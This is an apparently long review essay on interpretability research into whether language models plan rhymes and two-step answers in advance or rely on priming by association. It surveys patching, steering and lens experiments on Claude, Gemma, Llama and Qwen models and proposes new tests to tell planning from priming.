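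The researchers traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention on the last word of line one. Replacing the output of those three did almost nothing, but replacing the output of all five redirected the rhyme in 46% of cases. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the last word, recorded what the five heads then wrote to the line break, and inserted only that output into a normal run. This redirected 57% of rhymes, 90% as many as the best single-layer patch. Random sets of heads had no effect.

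Replacing the output of the MLP layers at the line break had no such effect either. This hints that the model stores a sound there rather than a particular rhyme word, because choosing a word from a sound seems like a job for MLP layers, whereas attention is well suited to copying the sound from one token to another. The evidence is weak, because the MLP layers could still compute candidate words from the sound that the attention heads copy.

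The two teams' results are easiest to compare on Gemma3 27B, where they agree. Ma and Rui's patch shows that the model mostly follows the line break when the line break and the last word disagree, while Maar and colleagues' blocking experiment shows that the model can still rhyme without the line break. Cue retrieval from the last word alone therefore can't explain how this model normally rhymes.

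Size doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma2 9B does, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't appear to. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge the comma and line break into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate. But Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B tokenize text the same way, and only the 27B model appears to use the line break. Ma and Rui don't identify the cause.

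### Jacopin's stress test

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Jacopin looked for the effect in four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders and one consumer graphics card. His results are weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but he tried several ways of finding a plan on the line break and reported how large an effect each could have missed.

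He began with four-line poems that lacked only their last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for words rhyming with "about", injected a feature for "around", and tried this at each token in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" rose from almost nothing to 0.48, but only when he steered the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme. A similar intervention in Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.85 at the same position. Steering the line breaks had no effect. The effects in Qwen3 were below 1%.

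*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first presented these peaks as a replication of the planning site in Claude. (Prolepsis is Jacopin's name for an early commitment that no later layer corrects.) He corrected the claim in July 2026. The effect was confined to one token, but that was the final token rather than the line break. He also withdrew an analysis that seemed to show rhyme features active at the final token, because his code had read the model's activity from the wrong point. At the correct point, those activations were zero. The steering results did not depend on this error.

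In the new paper, Jacopin also tested whether the peak at the final token has anything to do with rhyme, by replacing the injected feature with random ones, ten for each of three combinations of model and transcoder. In 25 of the 30 cases, the random feature's effect on the word it most promotes also peaked at the final token. But the probability of that word never rose above 0.3%. Random directions didn't bring the intended rhyme word close to its steered probability either.

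The size of the effect in Gemma and Llama therefore depended on the rhyme features, but its location mostly didn't. Anything added at the final token feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so a position sweep should peak there for almost any feature. This doesn't explain the peak in Claude, which was at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

A prompt that lacks only its last word also leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore stopped the poem at the line break after line three, steered the models there, and let them write the whole fourth line. The injected word opened 703 of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B and 470 of 540 from Llama 3.2 1B. In a typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out," the injection determined the first word, but the line still ended on the poem's original rhyme.

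The number of Gemma lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines ended by repeating "around" itself. Without them, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin also reports stricter counts in which steering makes the new rhyme less common. These are hard to interpret because they exclude lines that contain "around" before the end, and nearly every steered line has it there.

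The injected features might have been the wrong ones, so his last test used patching. He prepared pairs of poems that were identical through line three except for that line's final word, which set a different rhyme. He then replaced the activity on one poem's line break with the activity from the other's at every layer. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

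Gemma 2 2B rhymed in only 20% to 42% of lines on poems of this kind, so even a perfect patch would have fallen well short of 100%. If the line break had carried all the rhyme information, the patch should have changed the rhyme in roughly that share of lines, but it did so in less than 1%. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems for Jacopin to run the test on it.

The activity on the two line breaks did differ, and patching it could change the next word. The new line opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. The line break thus contained some information about the preceding word, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme. This is close to passive attention accumulation, which Ma and Rui proposed for larger models.

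One of three explanations Jacopin considers for his results is that planning at the line break appears only in models larger than his. The results fit this explanation but can't be used to test it, and the absence of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B means that scale alone isn't enough.

Another possibility is that the models have plans his transcoders can't detect. He searched for features that directly promote rhyme words, so he may have missed any that represent a planned word more abstractly. The features he suppressed were also inactive at the final token, so he never repeated the original test of removing an active target. To find other candidates, he checked every feature active on the line breaks, and those that pointed to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. The patching test is stronger evidence against hidden plans because it needs no transcoder, but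 it covers only one model.

The remaining reading is improvisation, in which the model selects its rhyme only when it has to write it. Jacopin considers this the simplest account, but calls it an inference from absence. He presented it as a finding in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew that claim after reviewers objected.

They were right to object, because the patch left the last word of line three untouched. A small model might activate candidate rhymes on that word and use them from there, without involving the line break. Steering the word wouldn't show whether this happens, because it would change the cue along with any target stored on the same token. So the lack of an effect at the line break doesn't show that the model stored nothing anywhere, although an effect there does show that the model stored something there and used it.

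### From a stored sound to a goal

The best evidence about what the line break holds comes from a sparse autoencoder. Like a transcoder, this auxiliary network breaks a model's activity into features, but it does so by reconstructing the activity at a single place. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it was also active on the line break after the first line, but not on the one after the second. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the rhyming words but not on the line breaks, as we'd expect from a model that can't be steered there.

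In Gemma2 9B, the rhyme feature activates only at the line break where another rhyme is due, although both line breaks in a rhyming couplet follow a word with the same sound. This is difficult to explain by passive accumulation, because leakage from the preceding word should activate the feature at both. The feature can also control the rhyme. When the researchers used two such features to steer the model from "-eep" to "-ight", it produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

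But a feature that responds to "night", "light" and "bright" alike represents their shared sound and doesn't specify which word will be used. To test whether the line break also encodes the specific word, the team tried steering between "light" and "night", which both rhyme with the first line's ending, "tight". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than the same method had on the rhyme family.

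The result for Gemma3 27B suggests that the larger model keeps some information about the word itself. The result could also reflect meaning, because lines that lead to "light" tend to be about brighter things than lines that lead to "night". The evidence for either explanation is weak, because only a few first lines were suggestive enough for the researchers to compute these vectors.

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to store something more specific than a rhyme, since "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme but had separate features on the line break. None of the open models has shown such clear control over individual words. Gemma's results can therefore support the claim that a language model stores a rhyme on the line break and uses it later, but they can't confirm that it chooses the word there.

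Even if the model stores a rhyme word, that word need not be a goal. Priming and planning differ in how the model uses the word while writing the rest of the line, regardless of where it is stored. Even in Gemma-3-27B, where the route from the last word to the line break is best understood, Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme. Their five heads could deliver a sound that the model uses only for the last word, or one that it uses to choose every word of the line.

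## Intermediate facts as priming through a middle term

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The answer is the next word, so the model doesn't have to compose a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model takes both steps or relies on a shortcut, such as a similar sentence memorized from its training text.

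### From Dallas to Austin

In the researchers' attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features both feed "say Austin" features, which promote the output. The researchers conclude that the model does reason in two steps here, but that it also uses a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

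Researchers tested the graph on the real model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's completions were no longer capitals.

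Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the middle term. They found features for California by analysing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though places that aren't US states needed stronger injections. The researchers suggest that features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism that the prompt has set up.

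### Where two associations meet

The skeptic can describe all of this as mediated priming with a second cue. "Dallas" primes "Texas", "Texas" and "capital" both prime "Austin", and the model answers with the word that both cues prime.

The skeptic's account doesn't predict "Houston" when both Texas and "capital" are active. It might well do so if Texas were the only active concept, because Houston is at least as strongly associated with Dallas and Texas as Austin is. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Austin and Sacramento each have an association of 1 with their own state and 1 with "capital", while Houston and Los Angeles each have 1.5 with their state and none with "capital". Each cell adds up the support a city receives.

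| City | Nothing changed | "Dallas" suppressed | "Capital" suppressed | California in place of Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Houston | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sacramento | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Los Angeles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The sums reproduce the results. Austin wins when nothing changes, a city that isn't a capital wins without "capital", and Sacramento wins after the swap. Suppressing "Dallas" produces a tie between capitals in the sums, but Lindsey and colleagues held the features at a negative multiple of their usual value, which would put Austin behind the others. It also fits that places outside the United States needed stronger injections, since the word "state" in the prompt presumably supports the capitals of states.

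Swapping the Texas features for California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". This should not have happened if the model had only memorised the whole sentence, or if no later layer used the Texas features, so the model must be able to use the middle term. It is harder to say how much the model normally depends on the middle term compared with the shortcut, because a strong enough intervention could overpower a shortcut that matters in ordinary use.

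A model that adds up associations, rather than looking up the capital, could answer with a city that isn't the capital if its link to the state is strong enough. Raising the association between Los Angeles and California to 2.5 changes the answer after the swap to "Los Angeles". Such a model should make more mistakes on states such as Illinois, where Chicago is far better known than the capital, Springfield. The Dallas prompt is a poor test of this because Austin is itself a famous city.

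### Whether the relation matters

The deeper difference between association and inference concerns the relation. Let $a_x$ be the activation of a possible middle term $x$, and let $w$ be a possible answer. Plain association and relational recall give $w$ the scores

$$\sum_x a_x\,s(w,x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_x a_x\,M_r(w,x).$$

In plain association, $s$ is the same for every question, and "capital" is just one more active concept in the sum. In relational recall, the relation $r$ determines which set of links $M_r$ the model uses. Texas leads to Austin under "capital of" and to Houston under "largest city of".

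Reversing the relation and asking for the state whose capital is Austin wouldn't rule out plain association, because "Austin" and "state" both prime "Texas". Finding links that work in only one direction wouldn't rule it out either, because one-way associations seem to be common. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A.

A more useful test would keep the words but change their roles. Texas lies south of Oklahoma, and Kansas lies north of it, so "the capital of the state south of Oklahoma" is Austin, while "the capital of the state that Oklahoma is south of" is Topeka. Both phrases activate Oklahoma, south, state and capital, so plain association predicts the same answer to both. The skeptic could treat "south of Oklahoma" as a single cue with its own associations. But if a model formed the right associations for thousands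 of unfamiliar phrases, it would be hard to distinguish from a model that understood the relation.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, ran a related test on Meta's open Llama 2 models. They built 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated middle term is Stevie Wonder. To estimate how strongly a model recalled him, they converted its activity at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" directly into token probabilities and took the log probability of the first token of his name.

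They then changed either the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", and counted how often the original phrase produced stronger recall. For the second step, they nudged the model's activity in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the output moved closer to the model's answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the rate at the best layer, and chance is 50% in each row.

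| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is stronger than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is stronger than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Stronger recall improves agreement with the one-step answer | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Both steps succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely across the 52 types of question, with up to 23% of the types showing strong evidence of both steps.

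The second row is a problem for the idea that "Superstition" alone activates Stevie Wonder, because the song appears in both versions of the prompt. But "singer" may also prime Stevie Wonder, and "plagiarist" presumably does not. Two separate associations, one with the song and one with the word "singer", could therefore pass both tests. Comparing all four combinations would help. If $R$ is the strength of recall, the quantity to measure is

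$$R(\text{Superstition, singer}) - R(\text{Superstition, plagiarist}) - R(\text{Thriller, singer}) + R(\text{Thriller, plagiarist}).$$

If the song and the relation each contribute a fixed amount, this value is roughly zero. A clearly positive value would mean that "singer" contributes more to Stevie Wonder when the song is his.

The third row doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, since priming Stevie Wonder should also prime his mother's name. On either account, it is odd that the step from Stevie Wonder to his mother did not improve with model size when the first step did.

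Findings in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) suggest that the contrast may be less sharp inside a model. The researchers found that a model's middle layers represent a whole set of possible intermediate answers at once, and that they could model the final prediction with a simple linear transformation from one category of concepts to another. Having several candidates active together looks like spreading activation, but a linear map from states to their capitals is also exactly what $M_r$ describes. A model built this way would add up associations using a separate set of links for each relation, which is enough for two-step recall.

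### Shortcuts and newly taught facts

In tests on real facts, a model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut that skips the intermediate fact. Suppose it has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The 1984 games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States, but the model could give that answer just because Johansson is American. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when direct shortcuts were unavailable.

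Yang's later work tried to measure two-step recall without such shortcuts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, infer from it that memorisation explains most, but not all, of the correct answers models give to two-step questions without writing out the steps. They add that nobody can filter a whole training corpus well enough to be sure. The model may also have memorised the answer to the Dallas prompt, because Dallas, Texas and Austin must appear together in many documents.

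Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing facts. They created 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city, and taught them to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-step question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, and the two-step questions served as the test.

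The models recalled the separate facts, and did well on the held-back questions when they could write out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure loss, it was about the same for the correct answers as for randomly shuffled ones.

This failure is a problem for the skeptic too. If activation spread from "Russ" through "Hay" to "Showing", the right city should have had at least a small advantage. After fine-tuning, the models could evidently get from Russ to Hay when they had to say "Hay", but not when Hay was only a middle term.

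One possible reason is the order of the layers. If the fact about Hay's birthplace sits in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the model retrieves Hay too late to look up the city. Biran and colleagues studied this kind of failure in 2024. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites their work among studies in which models retrieved the middle term correctly but higher layers often did not use it.

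To test whether facts stored in the wrong order across layers explain the low accuracy without written steps, Balesni and colleagues trained facts about marriages into the first layers of Llama 3 8B and facts about birthplaces into later ones. Accuracy did not recover. They point out that if facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, so bad ordering alone could not bring accuracy down to chance. Training the model to represent the middle term at the end of the phrase describing it didn't help either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive steps correspond to successive layers.

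The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or prompt, or when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often correctly answer who created Kevin's favourite programming language. It can't have memorised that answer, because Kevin is fictional.

The researchers call this undeniable evidence that models can reason in two steps without writing them down. The result rules out memorised answers, as the swap of Texas for California did. But it doesn't rule out converging associations, because "Kevin" could prime "Python", and "Python" and "created" could together prime the name of Python's creator. Both accounts need to explain why the second step can use a real fact but not an invented one.

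### Swapping the middle term in later models

The most extensive recent evidence comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude models from the 4.5 generation without using a transcoder. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary that tends to make the model write that token, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

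$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the average effect of a small change there on the final layer, at that position and all later ones, across a thousand ordinary texts. Multiplying it by the vectors that turn the final layer into word scores gives one direction per token.

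On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's activity and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also tested 50 two-step prompts, swapping the middle term with a randomly chosen one of the same kind. The answer matching the new term ranked first in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

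The "ant" direction might already have partly encoded the number 6, in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the middle term took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the middle term before it has worked out the answer. Mediated priming also predicts that "ant" becomes active before "6".

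The lens picks up ordinary associations. When the model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". So finding "spider" in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model has inferred a spider. The swaps matter more because they show what later layers do with the concept.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whatever the prompt asked, and the model gave China's capital, language or continent as required. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, this kind of replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Getting different answers from the same replacement fits relational recall, although converging associations could also select Beijing from "China" and "capital".

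The skeptic has more trouble with an experiment on Spanish prose. The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whether the model had to name the passage's language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or detect a switch of language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

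If priming were the whole explanation, an active "French" should also favour French words in the continuation. The skeptic can reply that a page of Spanish already makes a Spanish continuation almost certain, so priming could have little effect. That reply is fair for the continuation, but it doesn't apply to a related experiment on line length.

The model read 11 passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. When it only had to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no number for the length. The number appeared when the model had to state the length or give the number's first letter. Replacing a count in the forties with one in the sixties changed the model's answer from "46" to "65" in one passage, and the first letter from "F" to "S". An association between the passage and its line length would have been available in every condition,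 but the model seems to produce the middle term in this form only when the question requires it. That is closer to what Neely called expectation than to automatic priming.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero, while tasks such as judging sentiment were essentially unaffected. This confirms that two-step recall depends on directions of this kind. It doesn't count against priming, though, because if "lion" primes "stripes" through "tiger", removing "tiger" would stop that priming too.

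There is some evidence that much smaller models also use middle terms. *small models have a global workspace*, a LessWrong post, tests the same ideas on models including two versions of GPT-2. Its author found a two-step mechanism that was "clearly there and clearly causal", even though the models could rarely report the middle term when asked. The two GPT-2 models answered only 7 and 15 of 90 two-step questions correctly, so the mechanism can't work very often in them.

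### Computing a nine without writing it

Arithmetic is harder to explain by association, because the middle term is itself a plausible answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", and the model correctly completed it with "27". To do this, it has to compute 9 as an intermediate step without giving it as the answer.

Their graph suggests that features for "4 + 5" push the model toward writing "9" by default, and that they also activate circuits that use 9 as an input to the multiplication if other features indicate that the expression has a further step. The researchers call these other features "expression type" features.

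Priming predicts the push toward "9", which by itself would give the wrong answer. The skeptic can add that "9", "3" and the multiplication sign all prime "27", as they might for anyone who has learned a multiplication table, and that the ordinary probability of "9" could be low in code of this form. But then the model also needs a mechanism that detects the form of the expression and determines whether 9 is the answer or a step toward it, which an association between concepts doesn't provide.

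Besides the graph, Lindsey and colleagues have evidence from an intervention on a different sum. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and is also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer*, for example, was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. The feature supplied the last digit, while other parts of the model supplied the rest of the year.

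Gurnee and colleagues examined a longer calculation in Opus 4.5, which correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens's top result was 21 about 70% of the way through the network, then 42, and finally 49 in the last layers, which is the order the calculation requires. Activation patching confirmed that the model used each number at about the depth where the lens showed it.

The order of the symbols matters here, as word order did in the Oklahoma example. Swapping 7 and 17 keeps the same numbers and signs but changes the value to 39. A model that used only associations with the symbols could not get both right. Some models do seem to ignore order. *Opening the Black Box* describes research in which models doing arithmetic without written steps often used a "bag-of-words" method, even for operations where the order of the numbers matters. Whether a model is computing or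 associating may therefore depend on the model and the problem, and correct answers to easy sums don't show which it is doing.

### Inference without a goal

Even the clearest of these cases shows inference rather than the pursuit of a goal. In the Dallas prompt, the intermediate fact, Texas, helps determine the answer, Austin, but the model doesn't choose any earlier words because they lead to Austin, so Hanna and Ameisen would not count it as planning.

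Backward planning in a couplet would run the other way, from a later word to earlier ones. An experimenter can show inference by keeping the associations fixed and changing the relation, as with the two questions about Oklahoma, but has to change whether a word leads to the ending to show planning. Passing one test doesn't establish that a model would pass the other.

The factual cases still have some bearing on the rhyme. If Claude can use "9" as an input when a calculation has another step, and can produce a line length only when a question calls for it, then an active feature does not simply raise the probability of everything associated with it. The skeptic therefore can't assume that "rabbit" does so in a poem.

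Gurnee and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to a couplet, which they describe as a case of planning rather than recall. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light," the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light." In the spider and ant example, the change from 8 to 6 is good evidence that the model uses the animal to find the number of legs. The change from "coming" to "morning" is harder to interpret because "morning light" is a familiar phrase. Either planning or priming could explain it, as with "sun and rain" in Gemma2 9B's couplet.

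## Experiments that could tell priming from planning

Most of the interventions on couplets show that an early feature changes later words. Priming and planning both predict that, so an experiment can separate them only if they predict different words. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a general, reusable test for planning, but a primed feature can pass it.

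### A general test for planning

Nainani's team wanted a test that would work on any prompt. They use features from sparse autoencoders, and they say that a model is planning for a later token if a single feature meets two conditions. The first is future-token encoding, which means that the direction the feature adds to the model's activity must directly promote the later token, and that token must be among the words it promotes most. The second is precursor influence. To test it, they subtract the feature's direction at an earlier token and let the model continue. They then check whether the next token changes, whether at least one word leading up to the later token changes, and whether the later token disappears.

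Claude's carrot couplet roughly fits this description if "like" counts as the next token, because suppressing "rabbit" changed "like", a later word and the ending.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every token of a 100-token prompt would take some 42 million runs. The researchers instead look for the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction of the next token, which usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 features. They discard features that promote no later token, group the rest by the token they promote, and suppress each group together. If this removes the later token, they work backwards to find the earliest place where suppression still removes it. They classify a feature as improvisation if it affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it. They give no verdict when the later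 token already appears in the prompt or when suppression produces nonsense.

On the carrot prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both conditions at any point in the line, and the features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last moment. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised, which agrees with Jacopin's result from patching the line break in the same family of models. But the test could miss some plans. Its autoencoders read only the output of MLP layers, whereas in Gemma-3-27B attention heads carried the rhyme to the line break. A plan stored as a sound might also fail the first condition, which requires a particular token.

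The team then turned to short Python exercises, taking the first 60 that the model solved. The procedure gave a verdict on 24 of them, 13 for planning and 11 for improvisation. Three of the planning cases are:

| Exercise | Next token | Later token | Earliest feature found on | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second element | a comma | "1" | "sorted" | the model closes the bracket |
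| Find the nth tetrahedral number | an opening bracket | "2" | "find" | the model writes a recursive formula, which is wrong |
| Form the largest number from some digits | "digits" | "sort" | the tab before the line | the model starts with "max_num" and never sorts |

The three changes in the sorting exercise are not independent evidence, because once the model has closed the bracket, it has nowhere to put the "1" that would select the second element. If an experimenter typed the closing bracket by hand and changed no features, the "1" would probably disappear too. The remaining evidence is that a feature for "1" supported a comma, and commas very often come before numbers in code.

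In the odder tetrahedral case, the feature sits on the word "find", apparently in the instruction to find the nth tetrahedral number, so the model had not yet processed "tetrahedral". Because attention runs only backwards, activity on that word can't represent a plan for the formula. Suppressing the feature may have disturbed the code for some other reason, since activity there can affect every later token. Nainani and colleagues also mention features that met both conditions even though only one of the ten tokens each promoted most was related to the exercise.

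The researchers ran the same exercises on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. On the tetrahedral exercise it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula until the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature. They describe this as a choice between competing plans, but two primed candidates would behave the same way if the wrong one were stronger.

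The imaginary writer that follows only associations would also pass the test, because suppressing "rabbit" changes its "like" and its last word. The test shows whether the words before the target change, but not whether the original words led to the target any better than their replacements did.

### Separating association from need

An experimenter can test whether a model is planning or only priming by finding a target whose required lead-in isn't one of its associates. Neely did something similar when he told people to expect part of a building after the word BODY. The experiment also needs a second concept that is just as closely associated with the lead-in but isn't a target.

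The article task can supply both. If the prompt starts with the completed example "Someone who cares for patients is a nurse", the natural answer about financial records is "an accountant". If the example gives a full title, such as "a registered nurse", the answer becomes "a certified public accountant", which still has the target "accountant" but takes "a" instead of "an".

The second concept could be "audit". The word takes "an" and is associated with financial records, but a person can't be an audit, so writing "an" doesn't bring the sentence closer to that word. A sentence that did reach it would more likely contain "responsible for the audit".

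The experimenter would inject either the "accountant" feature or the "audit" feature, at a strength seen in ordinary text, and measure the change in the log odds of "an" against "a":

$$D = \Delta \log \frac{p(\text{an})}{p(\text{a})}.$$

The following numbers are invented. Both concepts have an association of 1 with "an" and 0 with "a", and the injection activates them at strength 2. Before the injection, the probability is 0.10 for "an" and 0.60 for "a", whichever example the prompt contains. For the planner, with $b = 1$, the chance of reaching "accountant" in the short format is 0.50 after "an" and 0.02 after "a". With full titles, it is 0.10 after "an" and 0.60 after "a". The chance of reaching "audit" is 0.01 after either article. The percentages show how often the model picks "an" when it writes one of the two articles. Without injection, it does so 14% of the time.

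| Injected feature | Natural answer | $D$ under priming | "An" under priming | $D$ under planning | "An" under planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | an accountant | 2.0 | 55% | 3.2 | 81% |
| accountant | a certified public accountant | 2.0 | 55% | −1.8 | 3% |
| audit | an accountant | 2.0 | 55% | 0 | 14% |
| audit | a certified public accountant | 2.0 | 55% | 0 | 14% |

Only the first row resembles the experiments that researchers have run, and there both rules predict more "an". All four rows combine into one number:

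$$C = (D_{\text{accountant, short}} - D_{\text{accountant, full}}) - (D_{\text{audit, short}} - D_{\text{audit, full}}).$$

$C$ is 0 under priming and about 5 under planning. A fixed association contributes equally to all four terms and cancels, so $C$ would also detect planning in a model that does both. A real experiment would need many nouns. If $C$ varied between nouns with a standard deviation of 3, an experiment with 30 nouns would have a standard error of about 0.55. That is small enough to easily distinguish a mean $C$ of 5 from 0, but not a mean of 0.5.

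The experimenter would first have to match the two concepts by injecting each into sentences that don't call for an answer and keeping only pairs that raise the probability of "an" equally. Many nouns may barely raise it, since noun features seldom led the model to write an article in the children's stories in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. That would weaken the skeptic's case, because there would be no association to explain the large effect in the article task.

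The random features that the same paper used as a control can't replace "audit", because they usually have no special association with "an".

### Invented nouns

Another way to remove the trained association is to use nouns that don't appear in the model's training data. A prompt might be "People who repair clocks are orvanes, and people who sell candles are morvanes. Someone who repairs clocks is". The definitions use plurals so that no article appears beside either noun. Half of the prompts swap the two nouns, so that clock repairers are morvanes.

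The model can't use an association between whole words to choose the article here, because it has never seen "an orvane". A model that relied on such associations would choose the same article before and after the swap, while one that planned would select the noun first and change the article to match.

When the target already appears in the prompt, Nainani's team can't tell whether a feature for it reflects a plan or attention to the earlier word. Invented nouns have to appear in the prompt, but here both nouns appear equally often in every prompt. Copying recent words therefore favours neither noun, and only the question determines which one the model needs.

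A skeptic would probably reply that "an" is associated with vowels in general, including the one at the start of "orvane". A prompt can test this by defining two nouns that begin with "h" and saying that the "h" is silent in one and pronounced in the other. An association between first letters and articles would then favour the same article for both nouns. Each prompt contains both descriptions, so the phrase "silent h" can't determine the article either. To choose correctly, the model would have to connect the pronunciation with the noun it was about to write.

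Before scoring the articles, the experimenter should check that the model writes the right noun when the prompt doesn't call for an article. The model also needs to be fairly large, because the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Defining the nouns in the prompt gives the model a reasonable chance of succeeding, since the models Balesni and colleagues tested could often combine invented facts that appeared together in a prompt.

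Success would count against priming through stored word pairs. It wouldn't show that the model can write a whole line to lead up to a rhyme, since the article comes only one word before the noun.

### Changing the task and keeping the cue

Researchers could also keep the carrot line fixed and change the instructions, requesting a rhyming second line in one prompt, an unrhymed one in another, and a rhyme that isn't an animal in a third. All three prompts contain "carrot" and "grab it", so the associations between those words and "rabbit" stay the same.

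If the "rabbit" feature is active on the line break in all three cases, the experimenter can remove it and measure how much the probability of "like" falls. Priming predicts the same fall in log odds in all three, if the feature was equally active in each. Planning predicts a fall in the ordinary couplet and little or none in the other two, where writing toward "rabbit" would not serve the task.

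The feature may be absent when the instructions rule it out. That would show that the task affects which concepts become active, as it did when Claude had to state the length of a line, but not how the model uses an active concept. The experimenter could then test this by injecting the feature weakly. A strong injection may override the instructions, since Claude ended lines on an injected "green" even though this broke the rhyme scheme.

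Banning a word by name creates another problem, because "don't use the word rabbit" contains "rabbit" and could prime it. A ban on all animal words avoids naming the word. If the experimenter does name it, a control prompt should name it just as prominently and allow it.

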